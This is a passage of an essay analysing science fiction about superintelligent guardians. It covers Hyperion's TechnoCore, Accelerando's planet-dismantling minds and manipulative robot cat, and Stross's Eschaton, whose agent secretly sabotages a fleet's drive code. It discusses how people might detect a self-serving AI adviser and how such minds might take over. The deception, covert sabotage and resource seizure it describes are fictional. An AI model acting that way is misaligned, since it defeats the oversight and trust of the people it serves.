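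Another approach is to refuse the machines something and watch how they react, since a carer can accept being needed less. If the Hegemony had announced plans for a travel network without AIs, an honest Core should have helped, or at least objected for reasons that humans could check. An adviser whose recommendations always increase its own role deserves suspicion, even if each one is sound. A clever exploiter might still give way on small matters, so the refusal has to threaten whatever the exploiter is taking, and people may not know what that is.

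People who leave often provide the best evidence, because they no longer depend on the manager for what they know. In Jack Vance's *Emphyrio* (1969), Ghyl Tarvoke grows up in a city where a welfare agency looks after everyone and the law forbids copying anything by machine. He escapes in a stolen spaceship and finds that the city's handmade goods sell on other planets, where prices are public knowledge, for far more than their makers are paid. He eventually discovers that the city's lords are puppets made by aliens who keep the difference, which nobody at home could have worked out from the lords' behaviour.

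The Ousters could have done the same for the Hegemony. Publishers Weekly's review of *Fall of Hyperion* describes them as a branch of humanity that "disdained dependency on the AIs", and they had lived without the Core for centuries. The Web's citizens saw them as barbarians, and the Core used that prejudice to frame them. When a manager says that everyone who has left is dangerous, it makes sense to talk to the people who left, as the Consul finally does.

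Messages from people who have left are poor evidence of their fate if the guardians control the mail. In C. M. Kornbluth's "The Marching Morons" (1951), an overworked intelligent minority secretly keeps a huge, foolish population alive. On a con man's advice, the minority persuades these people to emigrate to Venus in rockets that kill them, and sends their relatives forged postcards praising their new home. It does this because it is tired of doing all the work, not to extract anything from them, so a guardian that gains nothing from people can still be dangerous.

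Clarke's characters try both inspection and escape. Stormgren, the United Nations Secretary-General who deals with Karellen, secretly shines a strong light through the screen between them and apparently sees what Karellen looks like. He keeps this to himself, and he does not learn why the Overlords came. Jan Rodricks reaches the Overlords' home planet by hiding inside a model whale being sent there. By the time he returns, eighty years have passed on Earth and he is the last man alive. A better clue to the Overlords' purpose had appeared at a party years earlier, where one of them was reading through his host's large library on the paranormal. The guests were amused that such an advanced being would read what they considered nonsense.

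The Architect gives Neo his answer because the machines need his cooperation. Gladstone comes closest to gathering proper evidence. The Ousters' denial, the corpse and Severn's dream reach her separately, and all point to the Core. She still can't confirm the Core's role in advance, because the only decisive test is to destroy the network and see whether the invasion stops. If she had been wrong, the Hegemony would have faced the same fleets with its own forces stranded months or years apart.

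## Minds that want the matter, and minds that leave: Accelerando and its contrasts

The machines of *Hyperion* and *The Matrix* need people, so they have a reason to keep some alive. The minds in Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) have no use for people, but they could use the planet people live on. The book consists of nine linked stories (Glenn, 2022, *HADRON AGE SF (42)*) that follow one family through the 21st century and beyond. Manfred Macx gives away ideas that make other people rich. His daughter Amber becomes queen of a small realm near Jupiter, and her son Sirhan is a historian on Saturn. The family also has a robot cat called Aineko. Between scenes, Stross inserts bulletins on the state of the solar system.

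### From Mercury to the Earth

The new minds run on *computronium*, matter rearranged to do as much computing as possible. Stross measures progress by averaging computing power over all the matter in the solar system. The average passes a million instructions per second per gram in the 2030s. In the 2040s it reaches a thousand times that, then stalls because nearly all the matter is still inside planets, which have to be taken apart before the average can rise further.

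Mercury is the first planet to be broken up in *Accelerando*. A consortium of energy brokers turns it into solar-powered computers. Venus barely rotates, so huge superconducting loops begin to spin it up, and by the 2050s it is a spreading cloud of debris. In the 2070s Mars and the Moon are breaking up too. Dismantling the gas giants will take thousands of years. The computers orbit the Sun in nested shells, an arrangement called a Matrioshka brain after the Russian dolls.

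The new civilisation protects the Earth for a while, wrapping most of its biosphere "in cotton wool" for later study. In the 2070s Stross compares the planet to "a picturesque historic building stranded in an industrial park". A decade later the half-finished shells darken the sky, and plants die for lack of light. Machines copy the city of Brussels and rebuild it on Saturn. They will eventually do the same with the rest of the Earth's surface and then core the planet like an apple, and by the last story the Earth is gone.

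### Economics 2.0

People call the minds behind all this the Vile Offspring. The name comes from Pamela, Manfred's embittered ex-wife, who thinks the hopeful older term "mind children" is a lie. She compares the events to ethnic cleansing, in which a stronger group crowds people into a ghetto with few resources and then decides that even those resources are too good for them. The Offspring descend partly from uploads (people who copied their minds into computers) and partly from AIs and conscious companies that ran themselves.

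In the inner solar system, these minds have replaced the market with Economics 2.0, which allocates resources better than anything humans designed. Stross is vague about how it works but much clearer about what it does to a human who tries to join. Sirhan explains that such a person needs so many added parts that their conscious experience is no longer continuous. They become a log of bids and requests passing between pieces of software, which is very efficient but no longer a person.

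Uploading doesn't help, although many people expected it to. The early uploads could copy themselves and run faster than real time, but they were still human, and the price of human work kept falling. Sirhan says that people can't retrain as seagulls, and that retraining for Economics 2.0 is about as hard.

Superintelligences can displace humans without hating them. The Culture can keep people because its Minds don't try to maximise output, but in *Accelerando* minds that don't maximise output lose out to those that do. Amber says of such systems that if people don't get out of the way, "they'll reallocate you".

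### The offer on Saturn

The refugees settle in Saturn's upper atmosphere, in cities that hang beneath balloons of hot hydrogen. Gravity there is only slightly stronger than on Earth, and the cities could eventually cover nearly a hundred times the Earth's surface area. Saturn also suits refugees because, for now, it is of little use to anyone else. The only other use Stross mentions for it is as a store of fusion fuel for when the Sun burns down.

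Each newcomer receives a list of frequently asked questions that sets out the city's terms. Food, water, air, power, housing, plain clothing and monster trucks are free, and in return residents obey the law. They become citizens by asking, and the ability to ask is one of the legal tests of personhood. Citizens serve on juries and help to defend the city. The law bans slavery, nuclear weapons, machines that copy themselves without limit, the forced merging of minds and, for historical reasons, the founding of limited companies. The city is a democracy, but its executive is Aineko, a superintelligence that chooses to keep company with humans.

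These terms are generous, and anyone may renounce them. But the city's neighbours run Economics 2.0 or something newer, so a person who leaves for a richer world must either stay poor there or stop being human. Until somebody finds another refuge, the citizens are free to leave but have nowhere else to live well as humans.

Most of the newcomers are living for the first time. They are copies of dead people, which the Vile Offspring reconstruct from the originals' writings and their descendants' genes. The Vile Offspring then beam the copies to charities on Saturn, for reasons nobody knows. At one point about one copy arrives every second. Saturn has some six million inhabitants, so at that rate the arrivals would outnumber them within ten weeks.

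The copies can vote, and Amber is running for office on a plan to evacuate everyone before the Offspring come for Saturn. About 80 per cent of the population are copies and old-timers from Earth, and conservatives who want to stay put win easily. Sirhan suspects that the Offspring sent the voters to stop the refugees from using resources on an escape. Amber has considered a duller explanation, that the copies come from an automatic process that no higher mind is watching. Annette, Manfred's second wife, concedes that the Offspring may be leaving people alone.

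The refugees can't tell which explanation is right, but the arrivals change the election whether or not anyone intended them to. The refugees could protect themselves by keeping the copies in storage instead of waking them, but Amber objects that her society rests on the idea that less capable minds deserve consideration. If the refugees deny consideration to the bewildered copies, they would have no answer if the Offspring used the same argument against them.

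A minority escapes anyway. Decades earlier Manfred had helped some uploaded lobsters leave Earth, and they now have a starship and the seed of a *router*, part of an alien network of wormholes, or short cuts through space. With the lobsters' help, people settle around a brown dwarf, an object too small to shine as a star, nearly three light years from Earth. About 180 years later their descendants live in comfortable habitats spread over a hundred light years. The last story is set in one of these, New Japan, which is a shanty town by the standards of the Offspring.

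### What it costs to spare the Earth

The Earth receives just under half a billionth of the Sun's light. Seen from the Sun, the planet is a disc 6,371 kilometres in radius at a distance of about 150 million kilometres. Its share of the light is the radius divided by twice the distance, squared, which is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. A civilisation that lives on sunlight would hardly notice losing that share.

The Earth's share of the rock is very different, and anyone who spares it gives up about half the mass of the rocky planets. Mercury, Venus, the Earth and Mars have a combined mass of about 11.8 × 10²⁴ kilograms, and the Earth accounts for 6.0 × 10²⁴ of that.

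How much the minds give up by sparing the Earth therefore depends on whether they run out of power or matter first. If power runs out first, they give up almost nothing. The other three inner planets, spread over a sphere the size of Mercury's orbit, would provide about 140 kilograms of material per square metre. A rooftop solar panel weighs 10 or 12 kilograms per square metre, so the minds could catch all the sunlight with plenty of material left over. But memory takes up atoms even when it uses little power. Stross's minds are approaching one bit per atom, and at that point they can store more only by finding more atoms.

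The temptation to dismantle the Earth also grows as the work proceeds, because once Mercury, Venus and Mars are gone, the Earth is the large body that takes the least energy to pull apart. Overcoming its gravity would take about a week of the Sun's total output. Jupiter would take roughly two centuries of that output, and at least 25 times as much energy per kilogram as the Earth.

Even minds that never touched the Earth could kill the life on it by accident. Their computers orbit inside Mercury's old path, where they absorb sunlight before it reaches the Earth and must give the energy off again as heat. The Earth would still receive roughly as much energy as before, but it would arrive as infrared, which plants can't use.

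To keep the Earth alive, the owners of the shells would have to leave a gap for sunlight. In the 2040s they do leave one, a belt that runs all the way round in the plane of the planets' orbits. At Mercury's distance, a belt wide enough for the whole Sun to be visible from the Earth would let out about 0.7 per cent of the light. A round hole that moved with the Earth would let out only about 14 millionths, and machines farther from the Sun could catch most of that. Either gap would lose little light, but somebody would have to keep steering an enormous number of computers out of the way for as long as people lived on Earth. If the steering lapsed, the Earth could lose its sunlight without anyone deciding to attack it.

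A mind might also take the Earth apart for a less selfish reason. In the 2080s each gram of the new material can run through all the possible experiences of one human life within minutes, and the Earth contains 6 × 10²⁷ grams. A mind that valued those simulated lives as much as ordinary ones would regard reserving the planet for a few billion people as a terrible waste, even though the planet uses only half a billionth of the sunlight.

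### Why they stay at home

If minds like these can consume one planetary system, they could presumably consume the next, and no refuge would last. Glenn gets the impression that the same thing happens to every star whose inhabitants reach a singularity. In Stross's novel, Amber explains that the new minds stop at their own star because they depend on exchanging information with one another, which they do fastest where they are packed most closely together.

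Some invented numbers show how strong this effect could be. Light takes a little over six minutes to cross Mercury's old orbit. If a mind thought a million times faster than a human, a message across the shell would seem to take twelve years. A message to the refugees' brown dwarf would seem to take nearly three million years, and any mind that left home would be far out of date before it arrived.

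Raymond Arnold, who writes on the forum LessWrong as Raemon, doesn't believe this would protect anyone. His post *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story* treats the novel as a fairly coherent picture of a future in which AI advances gradually and no single system takes control, but he thinks it lets too many humans survive. Even if nearly all the superintelligences stayed at home, one that wanted to expand could threaten all the matter within reach, including the dim brown dwarfs where Stross's humans shelter. In the comments, he adds that somebody would surely rather rule a small empire with a few friends than live in the slums of a crowded brain, and he compares those who would leave to the Pilgrims. The objection is strong because Amber's explanation has to hold for every mind in the region indefinitely.

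One of Arnold's readers recalls the economic version of Amber's argument, that sending out a probe never pays because the whole economy will have changed a billion times before the probe arrives. The reader doesn't accept this either. Even traders who care only about the next moment could each buy a contract whose value depends on a slightly later one, in a long chain ending with a contract that confers ownership of the distant star.

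The chain would have to be extremely reliable. With a billion links and a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of failure at each, it would survive about one time in 22,000. But even those odds might be attractive, since Amber's starship weighs about a hundred kilograms, most of it sail, and planets like our four rocky ones together weigh about 10²⁵ kilograms. A better defence of Stross is that distant matter may be worthless to a mind that can't exchange messages with it at a useful speed. This defence works for minds that want resources for themselves, but not for a mind that would like copies of itself to flourish somewhere else, even if it never heard from them.

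The novel's events support Arnold more than its explanation does. The alien routers copy themselves from one brown dwarf to the next, so somebody launched expanding machines long ago. Manfred describes a distant group of galaxies where someone seems to have been mining the stars and something gives off immense waste heat. He concludes that the civilisations there left home. Even the Vile Offspring have apparently sent a starship to bring something back from a router. Civilisations in *Accelerando* therefore only tend to stay at home, and the brown dwarf settlements are safe only until one that does expand reaches them.

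The refugees may also carry the danger with them. Manfred warns that a colony could produce runaway minds within a couple of billion seconds (about sixty years), and that people who made this impossible would no longer be human. The settlements have already outlasted his forecast by more than a century, but they are still surrounded by technology that could produce such minds.

Arnold raises another problem, which he takes from the economist Robin Hanson. Once all the matter has been claimed, the population will grow until everyone is back at bare subsistence, unless something limits reproduction. New Japan gives away basic necessities because they are cheap, but they will stay cheap only while there are empty brown dwarfs to settle or the inhabitants choose to have few children.

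### What the cat is for

Stross responded in the comments that the book is much less optimistic than Arnold thinks. He said that its narrator, Aineko, is neither a cat nor benevolent, and that the human "survivors" of the last story are simulations that Aineko runs for its own reasons. Arnold replied that he had missed or forgotten this.

The text supports the first of these claims quite well. The last story begins with talk of visits to "the Macx dynasty", and its narrator asks, "I wonder who we'll find here?" The cat walks in shortly afterwards. Two stories earlier, Sirhan is planning a family history told from the robot cat's viewpoint.

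There is also good evidence that Aineko isn't simply kind. While temporarily in an ape's body, it says it keeps the form of a cat because humans always underestimate anything "small, furry, and cute". On Saturn it runs the city, supplies Sirhan with his best ideas as a historian, and plants Manfred's escape plan in his mind. In New Japan it tells Sirhan's young son, perhaps jokingly, that it will rip his face off unless he takes it to his father. Sirhan once made a bargain with Aineko and is terrified that the cat has come to hold him to it. But Aineko also negotiated the first refugee settlements at the brown dwarf, and New Japan might not exist without it.

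The claim about simulations has much less support. Stross's narrator describes one hall in New Japan as the physical world "or a reasonable simulation thereof". The system that runs the habitat also seems unable to detect Aineko when the boy points it out. Aineko running the whole place could explain this, but so could hacking, which caused the same trouble in the city on Saturn. Otherwise the narrator presents the family's homes, bodies and children as real. Stross also told Arnold that most of humanity is dead by the eighth story, but in the story itself the population is six billion or more, and most of those who still have bodies live on Earth.

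Stross was writing years after the book came out, and his opinion of its subject had changed. When the book appeared, he thought people could take advanced nanotechnology by the late 21st century as a given, according to an interview that Glenn quotes. In his reply to Arnold, he calls belief in the singularity a re-implementation of Christianity. This change of opinion may have darkened his memory of the novel a little, but the novel was never cheerful about uploading, which Pamela already dismisses in it as "the rapture of the nerds".

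If Stross is right about the simulations, New Japan is a zoo in the strict sense rather than a preserve. Otherwise, its inhabitants are free, though Aineko is still dangerous to them. They can't find out which is true, because Aineko would look the same to them in either case.

### Minds that lose interest

Stronger minds would have no reason to take the Earth apart if they stopped wanting matter or caring about the world people live in. The Polish writer Stanisław Lem imagined this in *Golem XIV* (1981). The American military builds a series of ever more powerful computers to plan its strategy, but Golem XIV finds war uninteresting and prefers philosophy. It ends up at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where it lectures scientists on human evolution and on the kinds of intelligence that might lie above its own. It believes that intelligence rises in steps, separated by zones that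 a mind can cross only by breaking off contact, perhaps for ever. A still more advanced machine, Honest Annie, has no interest in talking to people. Eventually Golem falls silent too, and the scientists never learn whether it reached a higher level or destroyed itself in the attempt.

In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), a lonely man named Theodore falls in love with Samantha, the artificial intelligence that runs his computer. She loves him too, but she is also talking to 8,316 other people and is in love with 641 of them. She and other AIs then find a way to run without matter, and they leave together. She compares her life with Theodore to a book she loves but has to read more and more slowly, until the spaces between the words seem almost infinite. Theodore is heartbroken. He writes a kind letter to his ex-wife and goes up to the roof with a friend whose own AI companion has left.

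A mind that needs no matter has no reason to compete for planets, so the film removes the problem of *Accelerando* in one line of dialogue. But Arnold's objection applies here too, because the ending depends on all of these minds leaving. A single ambitious one that stayed could be enough to undo it, and Jonze doesn't explain why none stays.

Departure also does nothing about the next mind. The company that sold Samantha presumably still knows how to make more, and Lem's generals could order another computer and try harder to keep it interested in war. A superintelligence that leaves people entirely alone also leaves them free to build its successor, which may want the planet. (The Eschaton, in two other novels by Stross, stays involved in human affairs partly to prevent rivals.)

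Cory Doctorow and Stross combined the two kinds of mind in their comedy *The Rapture of the Nerds* (2012). About a billion people still live on Earth. The rest have joined a cloud of minds that has dismantled the other planets and hidden the Sun. The cloud leaves the Earth as a reserve and keeps it alive with one beam of sunlight that follows it round its orbit. This is the moving hole described above, which takes little sunlight from the cloud.

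The minds have mostly lost interest in the people there. Now and then, though, they send down designs for inventions that could wreck whole industries and cultures. They don't force anyone to build these, but someone is always willing to. Juries of ordinary citizens therefore decide which ones to allow, and the hero, a Welsh potter called Huw who detests technology, is called to serve on one. The juries are a sensible precaution, and few preserves in fiction give their inhabitants such control over what comes in.

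A jury can reject an invention, but it cannot control the sunlight. Huw is eventually uploaded himself and has to plead for the Earth and its people before minds far more powerful than any jury.

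## Guardians that punish forbidden technology: the Eschaton, Safehold and the tech locks

The juries in *The Rapture of the Nerds* decide for themselves which inventions to refuse. More often in science fiction, a stronger power limits technology and punishes anyone who exceeds the limit. Stross, David Weber and Karl Schroeder have all written novels about such limits, which serve very different purposes.

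An enforced ceiling on technology has a forbidden act, a means of detection, a penalty, local enforcers and a guardian with a motive. A ban on campfires in a dry summer has the same five parts. It forbids lighting fires, a lookout in a tower watches for smoke, and offenders pay a fine. Campers enforce the ban locally by stamping out their neighbours' fires, and the motive is to save the forest. If it rains for a month and nobody tells the lookout, campers will keep paying fines after the danger has passed.

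How much a guardian has to forbid also depends on what it can detect. If it can't distinguish a dangerous technology from a harmless one that gives off similar signs, it has to ban both.

### The Eschaton's one rule

In Stross's *Singularity Sky* (2003), a superintelligence called the Eschaton emerges on Earth, and nine tenths of the population, about nine billion people, vanish. A century later, people from Earth build faster-than-light ships and find that the Eschaton has settled the missing billions on planets scattered over thousands of light years. A review on the website Fourmilab reproduces the message the Eschaton left on every world. In it, the Eschaton denies being anyone's god, says it is descended from humans and exists in their future, and commands, "Thou shalt not violate causality within my historic light cone. Or else."

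Violating causality means letting an effect come before its cause, as a traveller would by changing the past. The light cone is the region of space and time from which a signal could have reached the Eschaton, so the edict protects everything that might have shaped the Eschaton's history. The edict forbids nothing else, and after one enormous act of interference the Eschaton mostly leaves people alone. The colonists may wage war, enslave one another or set up any government they like, and the Eschaton has given them "cornucopia machines" that can copy almost any object.

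The Eschaton used time travel to settle the colonies. It sent people one year into the past for every light year of distance, so a colony 500 light years away already had 500 years of history when its founders vanished from Earth. Light from the colony's first day also took 500 years to reach Earth, arriving just as the founders left. If the Eschaton had sent them further back, people on Earth could have seen the colony before the founders left and been warned.

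### Why a fast ship can be a time machine

People with faster-than-light ships are already close to having time machines. In Einstein's theory of relativity, observers who move relative to each other disagree about which distant events are happening now. The disagreement in years equals the distance in light years multiplied by their relative speed as a fraction of the speed of light. At a distance of 40 light years and a tenth of the speed of light, the disagreement is four years.

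Suppose a ship has a drive that takes it anywhere instantly, as its own crew measures time:

1. The ship jumps from home to a star 40 light years away, and arrives at the moment it left by the clocks at home.
2. It fires its ordinary engines and heads away from home at a tenth of the speed of light. For the crew, "now" at home is four years earlier than it was before they sped up.
3. It jumps home and arrives about four years before it set out.

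The drives in Stross's novels don't do this in normal use, but a determined navigator can plot a course that does. Lebkowsky (2003), in *Charlie Stross, Singularity Sky*, introduced an online discussion in which Stross called the Eschaton partly "a mechanism for squaring faster than light travel with" the requirement that causes come before effects. Physics in his setting permits the violation, so somebody has to police it. (In Vinge's Zones of Thought novels, physics itself imposes the limits.)

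The Eschaton wants to stop anyone from changing the past and preventing it from coming into being, according to Black Gate's *You Will Know—Singularity! Singularity Sky by Charles Stross*. It can't wait for such an attack and then retaliate, because if the attack succeeded, the Eschaton would never have existed. It therefore has to act against preparations, and according to Strange Horizons it destroys any civilisation that even experiments with travel into the past. It may also want to prevent rivals, since it arose from computers that had begun to send information into their own past, and anyone who did the same might create a second Eschaton.

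### Turning neighbours into police

According to Fourmilab, the penalties behind the "or else" range from projectiles that strike a planet at nearly the speed of light to artificial supernovae that sterilise a whole interstellar neighbourhood.

A wider penalty gives more people a reason to prevent the crime. If the Eschaton destroyed only offenders, a peaceful planet would have little reason to care what its neighbours were building. But if a planet of a billion people has a one-in-ten-thousand chance each year of being destroyed for a neighbour's offence, its expected loss is 100,000 lives a year. That would justify spending a great deal on inspectors, spies and bribes.

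Rulers have long used collective punishment to enforce laws with little effort. Under frankpledge in medieval England, men belonged to groups of about ten, and each group had to produce any member accused of a crime or pay a fine. Neighbours knew far more about one another than the king's officers could.

In *Singularity Sky*, United Nations inspectors check how other worlds use the advanced technology that Earth sells them. The buyers accept inspection as a condition of sale because they want the technology. This arrangement also helps to solve a free-rider problem, since every planet would rather let another one pay for the policing. According to Hachette India's *Singularity Sky*, the novel's two envoys have orders to defuse the crisis or sabotage the offending war fleet "whatever the cost", before the Eschaton acts.

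Under frankpledge, though, neighbours risked a fine, whereas the Eschaton threatens to kill them, including children and people who have never heard of the offender. Its policy also makes blackmail possible. An unscrupulous government willing to risk its own destruction could partly build a time machine and demand money from every nearby planet in return for not finishing it.

The penalty also doesn't increase with the offence. A civilisation that faces destruction for its first experiment has nothing more to lose by continuing, and success would remove the only power that could punish it. A guardian that wanted people to stop halfway would have to offer them a better outcome than destruction if they did.

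### The New Republic looks for a loophole

The New Republic, the repressive state at the centre of *Singularity Sky*, keeps most of its subjects at about the level of 19th-century Europe. The Festival, a travelling civilisation of uploaded minds, visits the Republic's colony Rochard's World and drops telephones from orbit. It offers anyone who answers whatever they want in exchange for a story or an idea it hasn't heard. The revolutionary Burya Rubenstein asks for a cornucopia machine, and the colony's economy and government collapse within days.

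The Republic takes this for an invasion. Its admirals plan to send a fleet four thousand years into the future and back, so that it arrives before the Festival is ready for it. Fourmilab describes the mission as coming close to breaking the prohibition.

The admirals can exploit a real ambiguity. Rochard's World is 40 light years from the capital. If the fleet arrived there ten weeks before it set out, light from the battle would still take 40 years to reach home, so the news could not affect the decision to sail. On that reading, the fleet would not have changed its own past. But the Republic also owns imported equipment that sends messages faster than light. A message home reporting a defeat could persuade the admirals never to launch the fleet. The plan is safe only if nobody involved sends such a message, and the Eschaton has no reason to risk its existence by trusting them not to.

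Rachel Mansour, the UN inspector, travels with the fleet and recruits Martin Springfield, an engineer from Earth who is upgrading its drives. She doesn't know he already works for the Eschaton, which speaks to him under the name Herman. He puts an error of 16 microseconds into the drive code, which makes the fleet arrive slightly late, so the plan appears simply not to have worked.

Making the Republic's plan fail quietly is a much cleverer way to enforce the edict than a supernova. Destroying a civilisation for trying a loophole would show others that the loophole was worth trying, whereas a quiet failure suggests that it doesn't work. Quiet failure is also a smaller penalty, which the edict lacks. But it relies on deception, since the Republic never learns who defeated its plan.

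The Festival's automatic defences then destroy the fleet with swarms of machines that eat the ships. Martin and Rachel escape in a lifeboat, and the Festival moves on. Some of the colonists return to life under the old regime, while others settle in a transformed city where Martin and Rachel run a small shop until they can go home.

### A dead planet's revenge

The sequel, *Iron Sunrise* (2004), begins when the star of a planet called Moscow explodes and kills everyone there. Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2018) explains that stars of that type don't explode unaided, so somebody probably used technology that the Eschaton forbids. A hidden fleet that Moscow kept to avenge any attack has set out for New Dresden, a planet of 800 million people with which Moscow had a trade dispute. The fleet will arrive in 35 years unless two of Moscow's surviving ambassadors send codes to recall it, and someone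 is murdering the ambassadors.

Moscow's fleet can punish an attacker but has no working way to identify one. Its makers assumed that they would know who had attacked them, or at least that somebody would be alive to reconsider. The case also exposes a weakness in the Eschaton's methods. Artificial supernovae are one of its known punishments, so when a murderer blows up a star, people may suspect the Eschaton instead.

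The trail leads to the ReMastered, a totalitarian movement that hopes to replace the Eschaton with a god of its own. Herman has secretly advised a girl called Wednesday since her childhood. She runs an errand for him as her family flees one of Moscow's space stations, and killers later find them and murder her parents and brother. Rachel and Martin investigate the ambassadors' deaths, and Wednesday is drawn into the same conspiracy. DD-B (2005), in *Book Note*, complains that the novel never resolves the threat to the Eschaton.

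It never was, because Stross wrote no more Eschaton novels. In *From Dungeons to Singularity*, an interview from about 2005, he was still undecided about a final one. In 2010 he announced that mistakes in *Iron Sunrise* had left the setting "broken", and he published the outline of the book he would not write, in which the Republic's unpaid navy turns to piracy. According to *Charles Stross's Eschaton novels* (2013), he later explained that he had painted himself into a corner. In Science Fiction Book Club's *Interview with Charles Stross* (2025), he was building a different space opera setting, which includes a novel that is a homage to Banks.

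One likely plot problem is the destruction of Moscow. If the weapon violated causality, a guardian that exists in the future should have prevented its use, as it had prevented so much else. Missing an exploding star is hard to reconcile with the Eschaton of the first book, though an Eschaton that always succeeded would leave human agents little to do.

### Safehold: a rule without its reason

In Weber's Safehold novels, which begin with *Off Armageddon Reef* (2007), the people who imposed the limit on technology have been dead for centuries. An alien species called the Gbaba has exterminated humanity everywhere except the hidden colony planet Safehold. The Gbaba can detect advanced technology from a distance, so the colonists agree to give it up for a few centuries, until the aliens stop looking, and then to rebuild and prepare to fight.

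The colony's administrator, Eric Langhorne, decides that humanity must never rebuild. He and the chief psychologist, Adorée Bédard, replace the sleeping colonists' memories, so they wake believing God has just created them and the ship's officers are archangels. A new Church teaches that God permits only the power of wind, water and muscle. When a group of officers led by Pei Shan-wei insists on preserving the true history, Langhorne destroys their settlement with an orbital weapon. Shan-wei's husband then kills Langhorne and Bédard with a nuclear bomb and dies in the blast. The Church and the orbital weapon remain after their deaths.

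Langhorne's fear is reasonable. One transmitter could reveal the planet to the Gbaba. After a few peaceful generations, people might stop believing in aliens they had never seen, but they could still obey a religious command.

Removing the reason for the ban was also a flaw in Langhorne's plan, because nobody on Safehold could then discover that the reason no longer applied, or that it applied to radio and not to watermills. It also made any failure of the ban more dangerous. People who rebelled against the Church would think they were throwing off a superstition, and might then build radios with no idea that anything was listening, whereas the original plan would have left them a warning.

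The local enforcers soon develop aims of their own. *By Heresies Distressed* (2009), the third novel, describes the aftermath of a massacre in the port of Ferayd, where the Inquisition's clergy had urged soldiers to kill foreign sailors as heretics. Investigators convict the priests using the priests' own boastful reports. The sailors had built nothing that an alien could detect. The Inquisition was protecting the Church's authority, which Langhorne had created to hide the colony but which its officers now valued for itself.

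Nobody knows exactly what the orbital weapon will fire at. The heroine of the series, Merlin, is the mind of a dead officer, Nimue Alban, copied into a robot body that wakes some eight centuries after the founding and takes the appearance of a man. She helps the island kingdom of Charis with new numerals, better guns and better ships, while trying to keep to the letter of scripture. To learn whether steam engines are safe, she has to run some in an uninhabited place and see whether the weapon responds, which it doesn't. By *At the Sign of Triumph* (2016), Charis and its allies have defeated the Church's leaders and executed the Grand Inquisitor, but they have no way to override the weapon's orders.

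### Machines that no longer know their masters

Unlike the limit Langhorne imposed on technology, the one in Schroeder's *Ventus* (2000) is unintended. Machines called the Winds turn a barren planet into a living world for human colonists, but when the colonists arrive, the Winds don't recognise them as the people they are supposed to serve. The Winds tolerate villages and farms but destroy advanced technology, which they treat as a disturbance to the planet's ecology.

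Centuries later, a young stonemason, Jordan Mason, begins to have visions through an implant in his head. They come from Armiger, the agent of a destroyed superintelligence, who is on Ventus to take control of the Winds. Two visitors from other worlds who are hunting Armiger use Jordan to find him. Jordan learns to speak to the Winds, and by the end of the novel people and Winds can begin to deal with each other again.

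The Winds developed their own way of describing the world, and it contained no category for "owner". They were not hostile to humans and had no theory about what was good for them. Killing a tyrant or exposing a false scripture would have achieved nothing on Ventus, because the cause was a failure of understanding. The Winds could at least learn, whereas Safehold's weapon can only keep following its instructions, and everyone who understood them is dead.

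### Ceilings that people choose

Schroeder's *Lady of Mazes* (2005) makes the most attractive case for limiting technology. Its heroine, Livia Kodaly, lives on Teven Coronal, an enormous ring-shaped habitat divided into communities called manifolds. The inhabitants of each manifold decide how they want to live, and machinery called *tech locks* allows only the technology that fits their values. The locks are based on the idea that adopting a tool changes how people live. A town that adopts the car soon acquires wide roads, distant shops and people who can't manage on foot.

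Two manifolds can share the same ground because a system edits what people see and hear. Hunters can walk through a forest where their neighbours see a city. People move to another manifold by coming to care about different things.

Then an outside power breaks down the barriers, and Livia escapes with two companions to look for help. The wider solar system has few such limits. Software there arranges each person's life into a satisfying story, and many people find it hard to believe that anything they do matters. Livia eventually returns to oppose the invader. The contrast makes the locks look better, but Schroeder invented both societies and could have made the open one more appealing.

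Consent makes a tech lock very different for an adult who has chosen a manifold and could leave it. The lock is then a limit people set on themselves, as when a recovering gambler asks a casino to turn him away. The person who sets the limit also lives with its effects and can judge whether it is still worth having.

A child born in a manifold hasn't chosen its limits. The locks also help to form the values by which the child will later judge them, so contentment at eighteen is weak evidence that the limits are good. To be truly free to leave, young people would need to see other ways of living before they have to choose. Leaving can also hurt other people, because someone whose values change may drift out of the world that a friend or parent can perceive. The inhabitants' consent covers only the limits inside Teven. Far more powerful minds, the anecliptics, keep the surrounding region closed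 to outsiders, and most of the people there don't know it.

Consent also can't replace enforcement when one person's technology endangers everybody. Suppose Safehold had been divided into 500 free communities, each with an independent 1 per cent chance per century of deciding to build radios. The chance that all of them would abstain for a century is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 per cent. Tech locks suit things like cars and telephones, which mostly affect the people who adopt them, but they wouldn't have hidden Safehold from the Gbaba or protected the Eschaton from a time traveller.

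### A selfish ban and a caring one

The Eschaton forbids one thing, openly to protect itself, while Langhorne forbids nearly everything and says it is God's will. The Eschaton's ban is in several ways easier to live under. Most people never come near breaking it, and because everyone knows the motive, they can work out roughly what would provoke the Eschaton and set up inspections. The Eschaton also gains nothing by extending the ban to printing or medicine.

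Langhorne's ban has no such limit. Someone who wants to prevent radio forever has to prevent the study of electricity, and then the habits of mind that lead people to study it. Part of this difference comes from the guardians' ability to detect threats rather than from their motives. The Eschaton has agents and information from the future, so it can wait until somebody plots a suspicious course. Langhorne was planning for the centuries after his death, so he had to stop people many steps before they reached anything dangerous. A kinder administrator with the same weapon might still have forbidden far more than necessary, but could have told people why.

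The New Republic's limits on its own subjects are similarly broad. Its founders said holding back technology would guarantee everyone a place in society, but the rulers kept starships for themselves. In the discussion that Lebkowsky introduced, Stross told Doctorow that without access to tools and ideas, "you can be kept as a serf down on the farm" without knowing that anything better is possible. He didn't think sudden access was enough, though. The Festival's gifts also brought atrocities, and most people on Rochard's World went back to what they knew, because the new machines were unreliable and could kill anyone who didn't understand them. A guardian that has restricted technology for generations can therefore do further harm by lifting the restrictions overnight.

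A selfish guardian like the Eschaton is worse in one important respect, because it has made no promise to its neighbours that they could accuse it of breaking. A ruler who claims to act for people's good must at least explain why a massacre was good for them, and the investigators at Ferayd could hold the priests to their own faith. Fourmilab compares the Eschaton's remorse over sterilising a region to a baker's remorse over killing yeast.

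## Limits on intelligence built into physics: Vinge's Zones of Thought

In Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), the laws of physics differ from one part of the galaxy to another, and the strongest minds can exist only in the outermost part. Humans and millions of other species live further in, where those minds can't go, so no guardian has to keep them out.

### From the core outwards

Vinge divides the galaxy into four concentric Zones of Thought. In the Unthinking Depths, at the centre, human-level intelligence is impossible, so a crew that strayed in would become too stupid to fly their ship out.

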